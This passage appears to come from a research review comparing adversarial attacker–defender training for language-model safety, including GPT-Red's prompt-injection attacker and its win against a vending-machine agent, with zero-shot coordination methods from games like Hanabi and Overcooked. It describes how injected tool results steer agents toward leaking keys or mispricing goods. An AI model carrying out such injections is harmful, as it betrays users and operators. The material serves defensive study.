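| MAGIC, after 300 steps | 6.7 | 25.8 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| DACE, after 300 steps | 65.0 | 86.7 | 45.7 | 73.5 | 16.3 | 5.3 |

After 300 steps, MAGIC's attacker was worse than an untrained one against every model. MAGIC's defender failed only 3.8% of the time against that attacker but 16.3% of the time against DACE's, a transfer gap of 12.5 points. DACE's defender did well against both trained attackers, which Yu and colleagues see as evidence of a stronger defense. But the untrained attacker beat DACE's defender 10.3% of the time, about twice as often as DACE's own attacker did (5.3%), so this defender also seems to have adapted partly to the style of the attacker it trained with.

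DACE's defender also outperformed MAGIC's against every attack system that neither had trained with. Over six tests, it reduced attack success by an average of 4.3 points more than MAGIC's for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.9 for Qwen2.5-14B and 11.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The multi-turn X-Teaming attack still succeeded 79.1% of the time against DACE's Qwen2.5-7B defender, compared with 85.4% against MAGIC's. All 120 cells describe single messages, so filling them evenly doesn't prepare a defender for an attack spread over a conversation.

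### GPT-Red and its pool of defenders

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections in its own models. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained for about as much compute as OpenAI spends on the main reinforcement learning stage of a production model. Its training tasks are mostly ordinary agent tasks, such as searching the web, handling email or writing code, with one place where an attacker can interfere. Each round has seven steps:

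1. The algorithm samples a task, with its conversation and files, and picks a defender from the pool.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the result of a tool call, and gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking a key. The attacker also gets some of the information a real one might have, such as the user's last message.
3. The attacker drafts attacks and tries them on the defender, then submits one. The algorithm discards the practice attempts.
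4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something that an outsider couldn't reach. These earn a reward of 0.
5. The algorithm inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting and finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

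The third step makes GPT-Red more like a human tester than the attackers in Self-RedTeam or MAGIC, which write only one prompt. GPT-Red can see how the defender responded and revise its attack. In a separate test with a fixed attacker, revising attacks succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts.

In preliminary experiments, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against a single defender, and it often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders that were robust to different attacks encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses. To demonstrate this, they trained an early version against nine frozen defenders, then took the attacks that had worked on each defender and tried them on the other eight. The attacks often failed, which they interpret as evidence that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender.

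This interpretation is reasonable, but the test has no control group. An attack may fail on a second defender because that defender is more robust in general, and the researchers don't report the same test for an attacker trained against a single defender. The result also doesn't contradict AdvGRPO, whose attacker trained only against GPT-4.1 and still did well against three other model families. That attacker wrote new attacks for each target, whereas the GPT-Red test reused old ones.

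In one of several smaller experiments on the training loop, Wallace and colleagues tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages, using tasks where the attacker tries to make a model break its developer's instructions. Later attackers did better against almost every defender, including those from earlier stages, so the attacker was building on its old skills. Attackers trained against a defender that didn't learn were good against that defender but worse against others, and they were more likely to repeat themselves. Liu and colleagues found the same repetition when they trained only the attacker.

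A second experiment compared training a defender against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its attacks first, and an attacker that learned alongside the defender. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust on held-out tests. This supports co-training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the pool because the experiment didn't compare one defender with many.

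GPT-Red also worked on systems it hadn't trained on. The researchers tested it on scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which people attacked AI agents with hidden instructions. With GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios than the human competitors did, and in more than GPT-5.5 did as the attacker. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent, built by another company, Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing in a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals on the real system, including getting an expensive item priced at $0.50. The vending machine result is some of the best evidence that an attacker's skill can carry over to an unfamiliar scaffold, although it's a single case.

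### How GPT-5.6 did on attacks it hadn't trained on

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, mixed in with its other training. To test how well the resulting safety transferred, the researchers held back three kinds of material:

- **Attacks:** They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half.
- **Datasets:** They kept one dataset from each broad area, such as web search or function calling, out of training.
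- **A whole domain:** They left out agentic coding, in which the model edits files and runs commands.

GPT-5.6 resisted from just above 50% to 89% of the attacks on these tests. The range covers all three kinds, not only coding. Some of the tests consist of attacks chosen for their strength, so a failure rate near 50% is less alarming than it would be in ordinary use. Wallace and colleagues also warn that ambiguous tasks and grading errors keep any model from reaching 100% on some of their evaluations.

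In a mirrored version of the 2025 competition, GPT-Red attacked each OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onward and could test its attacks as it went. Its success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. The test left out the additional protections OpenAI builds around its deployed models, so the rate for a real product could be lower. However, the rate is an average over attempts, and a real attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, 25 attempts would produce at least one success 64% of the time.

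GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack in the competition's dataset. One was initially graded as successful, but a person checked it and found that the grade was wrong. The model resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate its own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had safety training but no practice against this kind of attacker.

These are large improvements, but they are limited evidence of transfer to new partners. OpenAI built the attacker, trained the defender and ran the tests, and nobody outside the company has repeated them. In the mirrored competition, the scenarios were new but the attacker was GPT-Red, whose attacks GPT-5.6 had trained on. Five of the six tests of direct prompt injection also use attack types that GPT-Red generated. The sixth is Tensor Trust, a dataset from an online game in which people attack each other's prompts. Tensor Trust and the competition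 dataset are the clearest tests against outside attackers, but their attacks can't adapt to GPT-5.6.

The experiment also has no version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI has trained its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, and each new model differs from the last in many other ways. Some of the improvement could come from GPT-5.6 being more capable in general.

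GPT-Red and all the defenders that Wallace and colleagues name in its pool are OpenAI models. The pool varies in strength and age but apparently not in developer. The tests therefore don't show how GPT-5.6 would do against an attacker built on Gemini or Qwen, which might find weaknesses that no OpenAI model looks for. The researchers also say GPT-Red has trained less on multi-turn attacks, images and requests for prohibited content. The smaller co-trained models did worst on multi-turn attacks.

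### Separating diversity from compute

None of these experiments shows that a more diverse pool makes a defender safer when everything else stays the same. DACE both changes the attacker's reward and adds replayed attacks, so its defender trains on more attacks per step than it would without replay. Yu and colleagues took their MAGIC results from the earlier paper instead of rerunning MAGIC. OpenAI's report of single-defender collapse comes from preliminary runs without published numbers.

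The ARLAS comparison is the closest to a fair test, because the two versions differ mainly in which saved attacker the agent trains against. Wang and colleagues don't say whether both versions used the same compute, but drawing an older attacker doesn't in itself require more episodes. They ran each version with three random seeds, and the population's 1.2-point advantage on AgentDojo is larger than the variation between seeds but small in practical terms.

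*TriPlay-RL* (2026) tests the effect of the number of defenders more directly, with an ablation that removes all but one of the models the attacker trains against. The attacker trained against several models had a higher success rate against all three test models than the attacker trained against one. But this result measures how well the attacker transfers, and a stronger attacker doesn't always produce a safer defender, as MAGIC's test with a frozen attacker showed.

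Research on games offers a better design. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) compared training against a population with ordinary self-play in two-player games. It used a simple population and kept the rest of the training as close to self-play as possible, so that other changes wouldn't explain the result. An equivalent experiment on language models would fix the number of attacks, the number of updates and the attackers' average success rate, and change only where the attackers come from. One pool could hold checkpoints from a single run, another attackers from separate runs of the same model, and a third attackers from several model families. Each defender would be tested against an attacker from a family absent from all three pools. If the second pool did as well as the third, a developer could get most of the benefit by repeating its own training with different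 random seeds, without using anyone else's models.

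## How zero-shot coordination trains agents for unknown partners

*Zero-shot coordination* means training an agent to work well with partners it has never practiced with. Researchers who study it in cooperative games have compared pools of training partners for years. The partners in these pools share the agent's goal instead of attacking the agent, so failures come from misunderstanding, and the shared score makes them easy to measure.

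### Why self-play produces private conventions

Self-play works well in two-player zero-sum games such as chess because all optimal strategies are equally good against an optimal opponent, so it doesn't matter which one training finds. A cooperative game can have several solutions that work only if both players choose the same one. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robots that have to swerve around each other. Each training run settles on left or right at random, so robots from separate runs crash half the time.

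More self-play doesn't fix this. A competitive opponent keeps looking for weaknesses, which forces an agent to face new situations, but once two cooperating copies find a solution that works, neither gains by trying anything else.

The conventions can become strange in more complicated games. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give a limited number of hints about color or rank. The team earns up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) found a self-play agent that hinted a particular color to mean "discard your first card". An agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

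### The lever game and Other-Play

Hu and colleagues reduce the problem to a game with ten levers. Two players each pull a lever without communicating. They earn a lever's reward if they both pull it, and nothing otherwise. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other. The players share no labels for the levers, so they can't agree in advance to pull, say, the third from the left.

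An agent trained by self-play settles arbitrarily on one of the nine levers worth 1.0 and scores 1.0 every time with its own copy. An agent from another training run also settles arbitrarily on one of the nine, so the two match about one time in nine and average 0.11. They would do far better by choosing the 0.9 lever, which both can identify because it's the only one with that value.

Self-play never chooses that lever because it maximizes the score J of two strategies that train together:

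π* = argmax_π J(π¹, π²)

Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' method, maximizes the average score with a partner whose strategy has been randomly relabeled:

π* = argmax_π E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

Each φ is a *symmetry*, a relabeling that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, the symmetries are all the ways to shuffle the nine 1.0 levers among themselves.

Suppose an agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p. After a random shuffle, its partner pulls each of the other nine with probability (1 − p)/9, whatever the original preferences were. The Other-Play score is therefore:

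J_OP = 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

This is 0.11 at p = 0 and 0.9 at p = 1. The curve bends upward, so its maximum is at the higher endpoint, p = 1, and the agent should always pull the 0.9 lever.

At the start of every training game, Other-Play relabels the game separately for each agent, using a randomly chosen symmetry. In Hanabi, the symmetries are the ways to swap the five colors. One agent's red may be the other's blue, so a convention tied to a particular color stops working.

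Hu and colleagues tested this by training 12 agents per method, with three random seeds for each of four network designs. The baseline was SAD, the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi at the time. Some versions also learned to predict whether each card was playable. The table shows average scores out of 25.

| Training method | With its own training partner | With agents from other runs |
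|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD + card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD + card prediction + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Scores with training partners are almost identical, so they don't predict how well an agent will play with an unfamiliar one. Card prediction helps even without Other-Play. Hu and colleagues attribute this to agents acting on what they actually know about the cards. Under Other-Play, the smallest networks cooperated almost perfectly with partners from other training runs, but scores fell as the networks grew and found more varied strategies.

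### Where Other-Play fails to settle on one answer

Hu and colleagues offered an informal proof that Other-Play is the best method two independent designers could agree on. Treutlein and colleagues showed that the proof assumes a single best strategy, and that some games have more than one.

Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. Matching earns 1 point, mismatching costs 1, and each player sees the other's first pull before the second round. The players can only guess in the first round. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their pull or by both switching. If they don't match, they guess again.

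Both plans are optimal under Other-Play and average 0.5 points. But if one player repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second, and the average falls to −0.5. Separate training runs learned different plans. This problem may also explain part of the almost 9-point gap between SAD + Other-Play's two Hanabi scores.

Treutlein and colleagues fixed the formal problem by having every designer train several agents and use the same scoring function to choose among them. They proved that this method is optimal, but argued that it defeats the purpose of zero-shot coordination, because agreeing on an arbitrary scoring function is much like agreeing on an arbitrary lever. They suggested that designers should be able to share only general ideas for an algorithm, not code, parameters or random seeds. They admitted that the line between an idea and an implementation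 detail is vague.

Other-Play also needs someone to list the game's symmetries, and it can't remove a convention that treats all labels alike. One Hanabi agent trained with it used every color hint to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that stays the same when the colors are swapped.

### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning, which several of the same researchers published in 2021, targets conventions that Other-Play leaves in place. In self-play, an agent interprets a partner's action by working out which situations would have led that partner to take it. This inference is what gives an arbitrary signal its meaning. Off-belief learning changes the inference. The agent interprets past actions as if they came from a fixed policy π₀, usually one that acts at random, but plans on the assumption that both players will follow the new policy π₁ from now on:

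Q(τᵢ, a) = E_{τ ~ B(τᵢ; π₀)} [ r(τ, a) + V(τᵢ′) ]

Here τᵢ is what agent i has observed, and τ is the full history, including the cards agent i can't see. B(τᵢ; π₀) is the probability of each full history given τᵢ, assuming everyone has played π₀. The value V of the next observation τᵢ′ also assumes that everyone played π₀ up to that point, with π₁ choosing the actions from then on.

For example, suppose an agent knows that its fifth card is red and that 40% of the possible red cards are playable. Its partner then hints red. Under a private convention, the partner would give this hint 90% of the time if the card is playable and 10% if it isn't, so the agent would conclude that the card is playable with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or 86%. Under off-belief learning, the probability stays at 40% because a random partner would give the hint equally often in both cases. The agent can still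 learn from a hint that a card is red, since the rules require hints to be truthful.

The agent also loses signals that a stranger would understand, such as people's tendency to hint cards worth playing. Researchers recover some of these by repeating the procedure with π₁ in place of π₀, and so on for several levels. Separate runs should reach nearly the same policy if they start from the same π₀ and use the same number of levels, so the designers still have to agree on both.

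### Fictitious Co-Play

Other-Play and off-belief learning change how an agent reasons or trains with itself. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, changed its partners instead. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed. Save each one at the start, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end.
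2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to get the highest average score with partners drawn from them at random.

Partners trained from different seeds learn different conventions, and their saved checkpoints provide a range of skill levels without extra training. Freezing the partners forces the new agent to adapt to them.

Strouse and colleagues tested it in a version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points by delivering soup. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game when the agent played with partners it hadn't trained with. The human imitator is a model trained to copy recorded human play.

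| Partner | Full method | Without checkpoints | With varied networks added | Varied networks, no checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human imitator | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Trained self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Varying the partners' memory and network size helped only when the pool had no checkpoints. Differences in skill evidently provided most of the useful variety in this game. The gain with untrained partners is less surprising, since agents trained with the full method had practiced with similar partners.

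Fictitious Co-Play also scored higher on average with human partners than self-play, a jointly trained population, and an agent trained with a human imitator. This was in a study where 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games, and they preferred it to all three. People spent much of each game standing still. Fully trained self-play agents rarely do this, so an agent trained only with them was unprepared for it.

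Fictitious Co-Play would still fail the lever game. Its 32 partners would spread over the nine 1.0 levers, so the best response is to pull one of those levers, which matches a partner about one time in nine. Treutlein and colleagues use this example to separate two goals. A best response prepares an agent for whatever partners the designer expects, including badly trained ones, while Other-Play assumes that the partner's designer was also trying to coordinate with strangers. Other-Play's choice, the 0.9 lever, earns nothing if the partner is a self-play agent.

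### Rewarding partners for being different

Different random seeds don't always produce different strategies, so later methods add a reward for diversity. TrajeDi (Lupu, Cui and colleagues, AAMAS poster, 2021) trains a set of partners together with one agent that has to play well with all of them. It encourages the partners to produce different *trajectories*, the sequences of states and actions in a game. Maximum Entropy Population-based Training (MEP) rewards unpredictability across the whole population.

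A common way to measure such differences is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For N partners in the same situation, it is:

JSD = H(π̄) − (1/N) Σ H(π_j)

H is entropy, π_j is the probability that partner j gives to each action, and π̄ is the average over partners. If one partner always goes left and another always goes right, their average is an even split with an entropy of 1 bit. Each partner's own entropy is 0, so the divergence is 1 bit. If both partners instead choose left or right with equal probability, the entropy of the average is still 1 bit, but the divergence is 0. MEP rewards only the entropy of the average, so it relies on the game's score to rule out partners that act at random.

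CoMeDi looks directly for incompatible partners by training each new partner to score well with itself and badly with the existing ones, according to *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). A partner could achieve this by recognizing when it isn't playing with itself and sabotaging the game. To prevent this, CoMeDi mixes self-play and cross-play within a game and rewards the partner for playing well from whatever position results.

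Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, measured how much these partners differ. Across five Overcooked kitchens, the average divergence was 0.309 for Fictitious Co-Play, 0.336 for MEP and 0.429 for CoMeDi. However, the two most similar MEP partners in one kitchen had a divergence of only 0.005, so a population can have a high average divergence and still contain near duplicates.

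### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

A population trained in one kitchen knows only that kitchen. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, kept ordinary self-play and changed the environment in every game. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), maximizes

J(π) = E_{m ~ M} [ S(π, π, m) ]

where S is the team's score and m is an environment drawn from a large set M. The idea is that a habit such as "walk three squares left, then interact" fails as soon as the kitchen changes, so the agent has to learn the task itself.

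The first test of CEC was a small game in which two agents must reach different green squares. CEC trained with varying square and starting positions, but never on the test layout. With partners from other training runs, it scored 0.931, compared with 0.955 for a player that always responds perfectly. Fictitious Co-Play did worse on the test layout, even though it had trained on it, and even worse on 100 new layouts.

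For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. They kept the five standard kitchens out of CEC's training but trained the competing methods separately on each of them. Every method trained for 3 billion steps. The competing methods included Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, a self-play method that makes one partner's actions partly random and trains a network to predict them.

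CEC had the highest cross-play scores of the main methods on the five standard kitchens, despite never having trained in them. Training CEC for another 100 million steps in one kitchen raised its score there but lowered it on new kitchens. Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero on 100 kitchens that none of the methods had trained in.

The human results were more mixed. Eighty people played, 40 in each of the two hardest standard kitchens. CEC and its fine-tuned version outscored ordinary self-play and Fictitious Co-Play but scored below E3T. Participants still gave the CEC agents better ratings for cooperation, and CEC collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC gives way to people and adapts to them even when they play badly, which lowers its score.

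### Varying both the partner and the kitchen

Zhang and colleagues question whether varied environments are enough. They found that CEC agents from different runs still develop conventions. For example, when a cook in a standard kitchen holds an onion just below a pot, some of the agents tend to walk left and others tend to move up or use the pot.

Their method, Cross Environment Co-Play (CECP), combines the two approaches:

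1. Train six agents by self-play across generated kitchens, as in CEC, and save early, middle and late checkpoints of each.
2. Freeze them, then train a new agent with partners drawn from this pool, again in a new kitchen each time.
3. During that training, also have the new agent predict the next state of the game.

The third part adds a penalty to the objective:

J = E_{m, π_p} [ S(π_c, π_p, m) ] − λ L_pred

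Here π_c is the new agent, π_p is its partner and L_pred is the prediction error. The next state depends on the partner's actions, so the agent must learn something about the partner to predict that state well. Zhang and colleagues could estimate a partner's skill level from the agent's internal state, and their estimates became more accurate as a game went on.

In a simple game where two agents must meet at the same goal, CEC scored about half as much as CECP when both the partner and the goal locations were new. CEC handled new locations well, and the drop came from new partners. CECP also had the best cross-play scores in Overcooked, on both the five standard kitchens and 100 new ones.

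In a study with 73 people, CECP scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi, CEC and another method called PACE. Participants also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. But the comparison leaves out E3T, the method that scored higher than CEC with people in Jha and colleagues' study, so it doesn't show that CECP is the best available partner for a person.

The partner pool alone can't explain the gain either. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores, and the CECP pool was no more varied on average than Fictitious Co-Play's (Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.299 compared with 0.309). However, the two most similar partners in the CECP pool were further apart than those in the other pools, which may matter more than the average. Zhang and colleagues added the prediction task because Jha and colleagues had tried combining varied partners with varied environments,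 without good results.

### Partners written by a language model

The diversity rewards described above compare actions, but different actions don't always mean different strategies. For example, two cooks can take different routes through a kitchen while both only carry onions. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model describe the partners in words first, so that they differ in ways a person would recognize.

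The model writes many more descriptions than needed, such as a cook who only moves onions to the pot, and then selects the best. To measure variety, the researchers convert each description k into a vector e_k of length 1 and take the average distance between pairs:

D = 2 / (K(K − 1)) · Σ √( 2(1 − e_k · e_l) )

Diversity is measured by the distance between descriptions, which is 0 for identical ones and about 1.41 for unrelated ones. Increasing diversity can produce nonsense, so another model grades each description on realism, relevance and specificity, for a total of up to 15. PopGen's descriptions scored higher on diversity than independently written ones (0.728 versus 0.446) but lower on quality (12.74 versus 14.45).

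Gemini models then turn each description into a short program that plays the game. They check the program's play against the description and revise the program if the two don't match. The final programs matched their descriptions in only about 66% of test games, compared with 43% for partners that learned from reward functions written by a language model. Finally, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent trains with the frozen programs and is paired more often with the partners it handles badly.

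Teiletche and colleagues tested the result in four games with hand-scripted partners that they kept out of the language models' prompts. The table shows the average score with the worst of these partners.

| Method | Choosing a meeting point | Gathering food | Hunting | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 31.2 |
| Self-play agents as partners | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.0 |
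| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.00 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.0 |
| MEP | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 11.2 |

PopGen has the top score in every column, but its lead is clear only in hunting. It ties with CoMeDi on meeting points and is barely ahead in gathering food. In Overcooked, its average was 31.2 with a standard deviation of 44.6 over five runs, so one or two good runs must account for most of that average.

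Fictitious Co-Play's zero scores in Overcooked contrast with its strong results in Strouse and colleagues' study. Teiletche and colleagues attribute the zero scores to a training population that mostly learned to fetch onions. The agent trained with these partners almost never had to fetch onions itself, so it failed when a new partner left that job to it. PopGen's agent divided its work almost evenly among the four kitchen jobs.

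Their most useful experiment varied the number of different programs in the pool while keeping its size fixed at eight. Each pool contained copies of one to eight programs, and the researchers repeated each condition five times with new programs. With one or two programs, every agent scored about zero with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst score rose sharply, to as much as 39 on average. Adding a fourth program improved the average score by 34%, after which it leveled off. A richer task would probably need more programs, because Overcooked has only a few jobs to divide and the test had only four partners.

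### What cross-play scores miss about people

Researchers use cross-play as a cheap substitute for human studies. A low score is a good warning, because an agent that can't coordinate with one from another run of the same training algorithm is unlikely to coordinate with a person. A high score is much weaker evidence that the agent will coordinate well with people.

Hu and colleagues show in Hanabi that cross-play scores, which measure how well agents play with partners that differ from them only in random seed, can be a misleading guide to play with people. They had 20 members of a board game club each play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 points in cross-play but 9.15 with people. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with people, well below its method's cross-play score of 22.07. It beat the self-play agent in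 15 of the 20 paired games and tied in two. The cross-play scores differed by 1.08 points, while the scores with people differed by 6.6.

One reason is that agents trained with the same algorithm can happen to share a habit. If every run learns to walk clockwise around the kitchen, the agents cooperate well with each other but not with a partner who walks the other way. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents from different algorithms, and CEC and its fine-tuned version still did best. That ranking didn't match the one with human partners either, because E3T scored higher with people.

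Training with a human imitator can help less with real people than with the imitator itself. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that agents trained to work with such a model did much better with it than self-play agents did, but the difference was smaller with real people. Scores also don't capture everything people care about in a partner. In Strouse and colleagues' study, a jointly trained population and an agent trained with a human imitator delivered similar numbers of soups, but participants preferred the agent trained with the imitator.

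These studies paired one person with one agent in short games set in small kitchens, so they provide little evidence about longer collaborations. PopGen has no human study, which Teiletche and colleagues say it needs.

### What the methods cost

The methods differ most in how many agents the developer has to train before the final one.

| Method | Training runs for partners | Training runs for the agent | What else it needs |
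|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 0 | 1 | A list of the game's symmetries |
| Off-belief learning | 0 | 1 per level | A model of beliefs at each level |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 32 | 1 | Storage for checkpoints |
| CEC | 0 | 1 | A generator of solvable environments |
| CECP | 6 | 1 | The same kind of generator |
| PopGen | 0 | 1 | Language model calls to write and revise programs |

The counts are for the versions in these studies, and the runs differ in length. TrajeDi, MEP and CoMeDi also train a partner population, either before the agent or alongside it. Their partners depend on one another, so a developer can't train them all separately the way Fictitious Co-Play does.

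Training Fictitious Co-Play separately for each of five kitchens takes 165 runs, while one CEC run covers all five and many more. CECP takes seven runs of about 3 billion steps each. At the speed Zhang and colleagues report, about 30,000 steps per second on one GPU, each run lasts a little over a day and all seven take about eight days of GPU time. But CEC and CECP both depend on a generator that produces varied tasks and guarantees that two players can solve them. Such a generator is easy to build for a kitchen on a grid but much harder for open-ended work.

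With PopGen, the effort goes into writing partner programs rather than training partners. These programs add almost no time to each game, but the approach works only where a short program can play the game competently.

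## Which coordination methods carry over to safety training

Agents in coordination research usually start as untrained networks and learn a single game. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about how people signal, share work and give way to each other, so it might cooperate with unfamiliar partners without special training. If so, methods such as Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play would add little to safety training.

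### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Early results were encouraging. *LLM-Coordination* (2023) paired language-model agents with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked and Hanabi. When paired with models that imitate human players in Overcooked, the agents outperformed reinforcement learning agents trained on human data. In Hanabi, they worked well with agents trained by off-belief learning. SAD, the reinforcement learning baseline, scored 22 points with a copy of itself but failed with those partners. However, each agent played only three games.

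*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) mixed two models in Hanabi teams. When each model played only with copies of itself, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and o4-mini 11.3. Teams of one Grok player and the rest o4-mini scored in between, whereas reinforcement learning agents usually do much worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. Fine-tuning small models on the game hasn't obviously worked better. In *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), fine-tuned versions of BERT and DistilBERT reached 23 points at best but averaged about 10.

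The reason for a failure can be unclear from a middling Hanabi score, so Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, built nine small games that each isolate one coordination problem. In Cat & Dog, Alice sees an animal and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, but the players have never agreed on what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10.

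If p is the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends, using the light earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average. Removing the wall guarantees 5, so the light is the better choice only if p is above 75%, and for two strangers p is 50%.

Frontier models mostly used the light anyway, and pairs from different developers scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro always used "on" for cat, which worked when it was paired with a copy of itself, but GPT-5.2 read "on" as dog. Gemini's written reasoning described the choice as arbitrary, but it still used the light to avoid the points penalty for the wall. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the right strategy. More reasoning effort helped Claude Opus 5 but hurt some smaller models, so a developer can't count on a more capable model to coordinate better.

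Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made them coordinate worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of the animal. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found better results in other games. Without communicating, copies of one model usually beat the game-theoretic equilibrium score in two-player games, especially when they had to pick the same action. Open-weight models fell below that score when they had to pick different actions, and most models did poorly in teams.

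### What each method would mean for a language model

For messages, the nearest equivalent of Other-Play's relabeling is a paraphrase or translation that keeps the meaning. Hayler and colleagues tested two such changes in Cat & Dog, renaming the light's settings "red" and "blue" and translating the game into German. Although the payoffs stayed the same, GPT models removed the wall more often after the renaming, and Qwen3-14B removed it less often after both changes.

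Some agents in these tests wrote programs to play the game, and many of the programs matched the words alphabetically, pairing "cat" with "on" and "dog" with "off". In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so the same rule reverses the pairing.

Other-Play relies on a list of symmetries, which Hu and colleagues could write for Hanabi but nobody can write for a language. Some rewordings should also change the answer, because a new framing can make a harmless request harmful. AdvGame applies an approximate version of the method to safety training. Its attacker rewrites requests without changing their meaning, and training on those rewrites produced most of the defender's safety gain. Unlike Other-Play, this rewriting varies only what the defender reads and does not remove conventions that the two models develop together.

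Off-belief learning needs a fixed policy to stand in for the partner's past behavior. In Hanabi this policy can be random because hints have to be true. Written messages can be false, and a random speaker produces gibberish, so the fixed policy would have to be something like an ordinary pretrained model, which brings its own conventions. The idea still suits safety training. If training partners only ever write "the user approved this" when it is true, a model can learn to treat the sentence as proof, and off-belief learning is meant to prevent that kind of inference. Hayler and colleagues suggest combining the principles of Other-Play and off-belief learning with GRPO, but they haven't tried it.

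They instead tried the simpler method of putting a short set of written principles in both agents' prompts. The principles told the agents to avoid any signal or division of roles that they could swap for an equivalent one. The models then consistently removed the wall in Cat & Dog. The failure rate fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But in games where partners could have built a convention as they played, the agents kept choosing the safe option instead, which is the coordination version of over-refusal.

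An automated search produced a second, shorter set of principles using two games and only Grok 4.1 Fast as the player. These principles also brought modest gains when different models played together, but not when separate attempts by the same model played together. This is weak evidence that written rules can carry over between model families.

Fictitious Co-Play builds its checkpoint population from separate training runs. ARLAS saves its attackers and GPT-Red trains against a pool of defenders, but neither is reported to use many independent runs. Saved checkpoints would also add less variety than they do in Overcooked, where an early checkpoint barely moves, because an early checkpoint in safety training is already a competent language model. To practice with careless or confused partners, a defender would probably need weaker models or models instructed to behave that way. PopGen's partner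 descriptions could supply these instructions, although Teiletche and colleagues used them only to train small game-playing networks.

Training a language model as a *best response* to a population of checkpoints takes a lot of compute. A Self-RedTeam run takes two to four hours on four GPUs, so 32 independent runs would take 256 to 512 GPU-hours. An AdvGame run takes up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs, so 32 would take up to about 25,000 GPU-hours. Storing Fictitious Co-Play's 96 partners as 8-billion-parameter models would take about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and all of them would have to generate text during training. Developers can avoid training the partners by using models that other companies have released, an option that Overcooked researchers rarely have. Those models are likely to have more in common than independently trained Overcooked agents do.

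### Why a good partner isn't always a safe one

Coordination methods usually maximize the average score over the pool of training partners. A defender that always resists 19 of its 20 partners and always fails against the last has a 95% average, but an attacker who discovers the weakness can imitate that last partner every time. A cooperative partner has no reason to look for such a weakness. PopGen's extra practice with difficult partners helps, but those partners are frozen, so they can't adapt to the defender.

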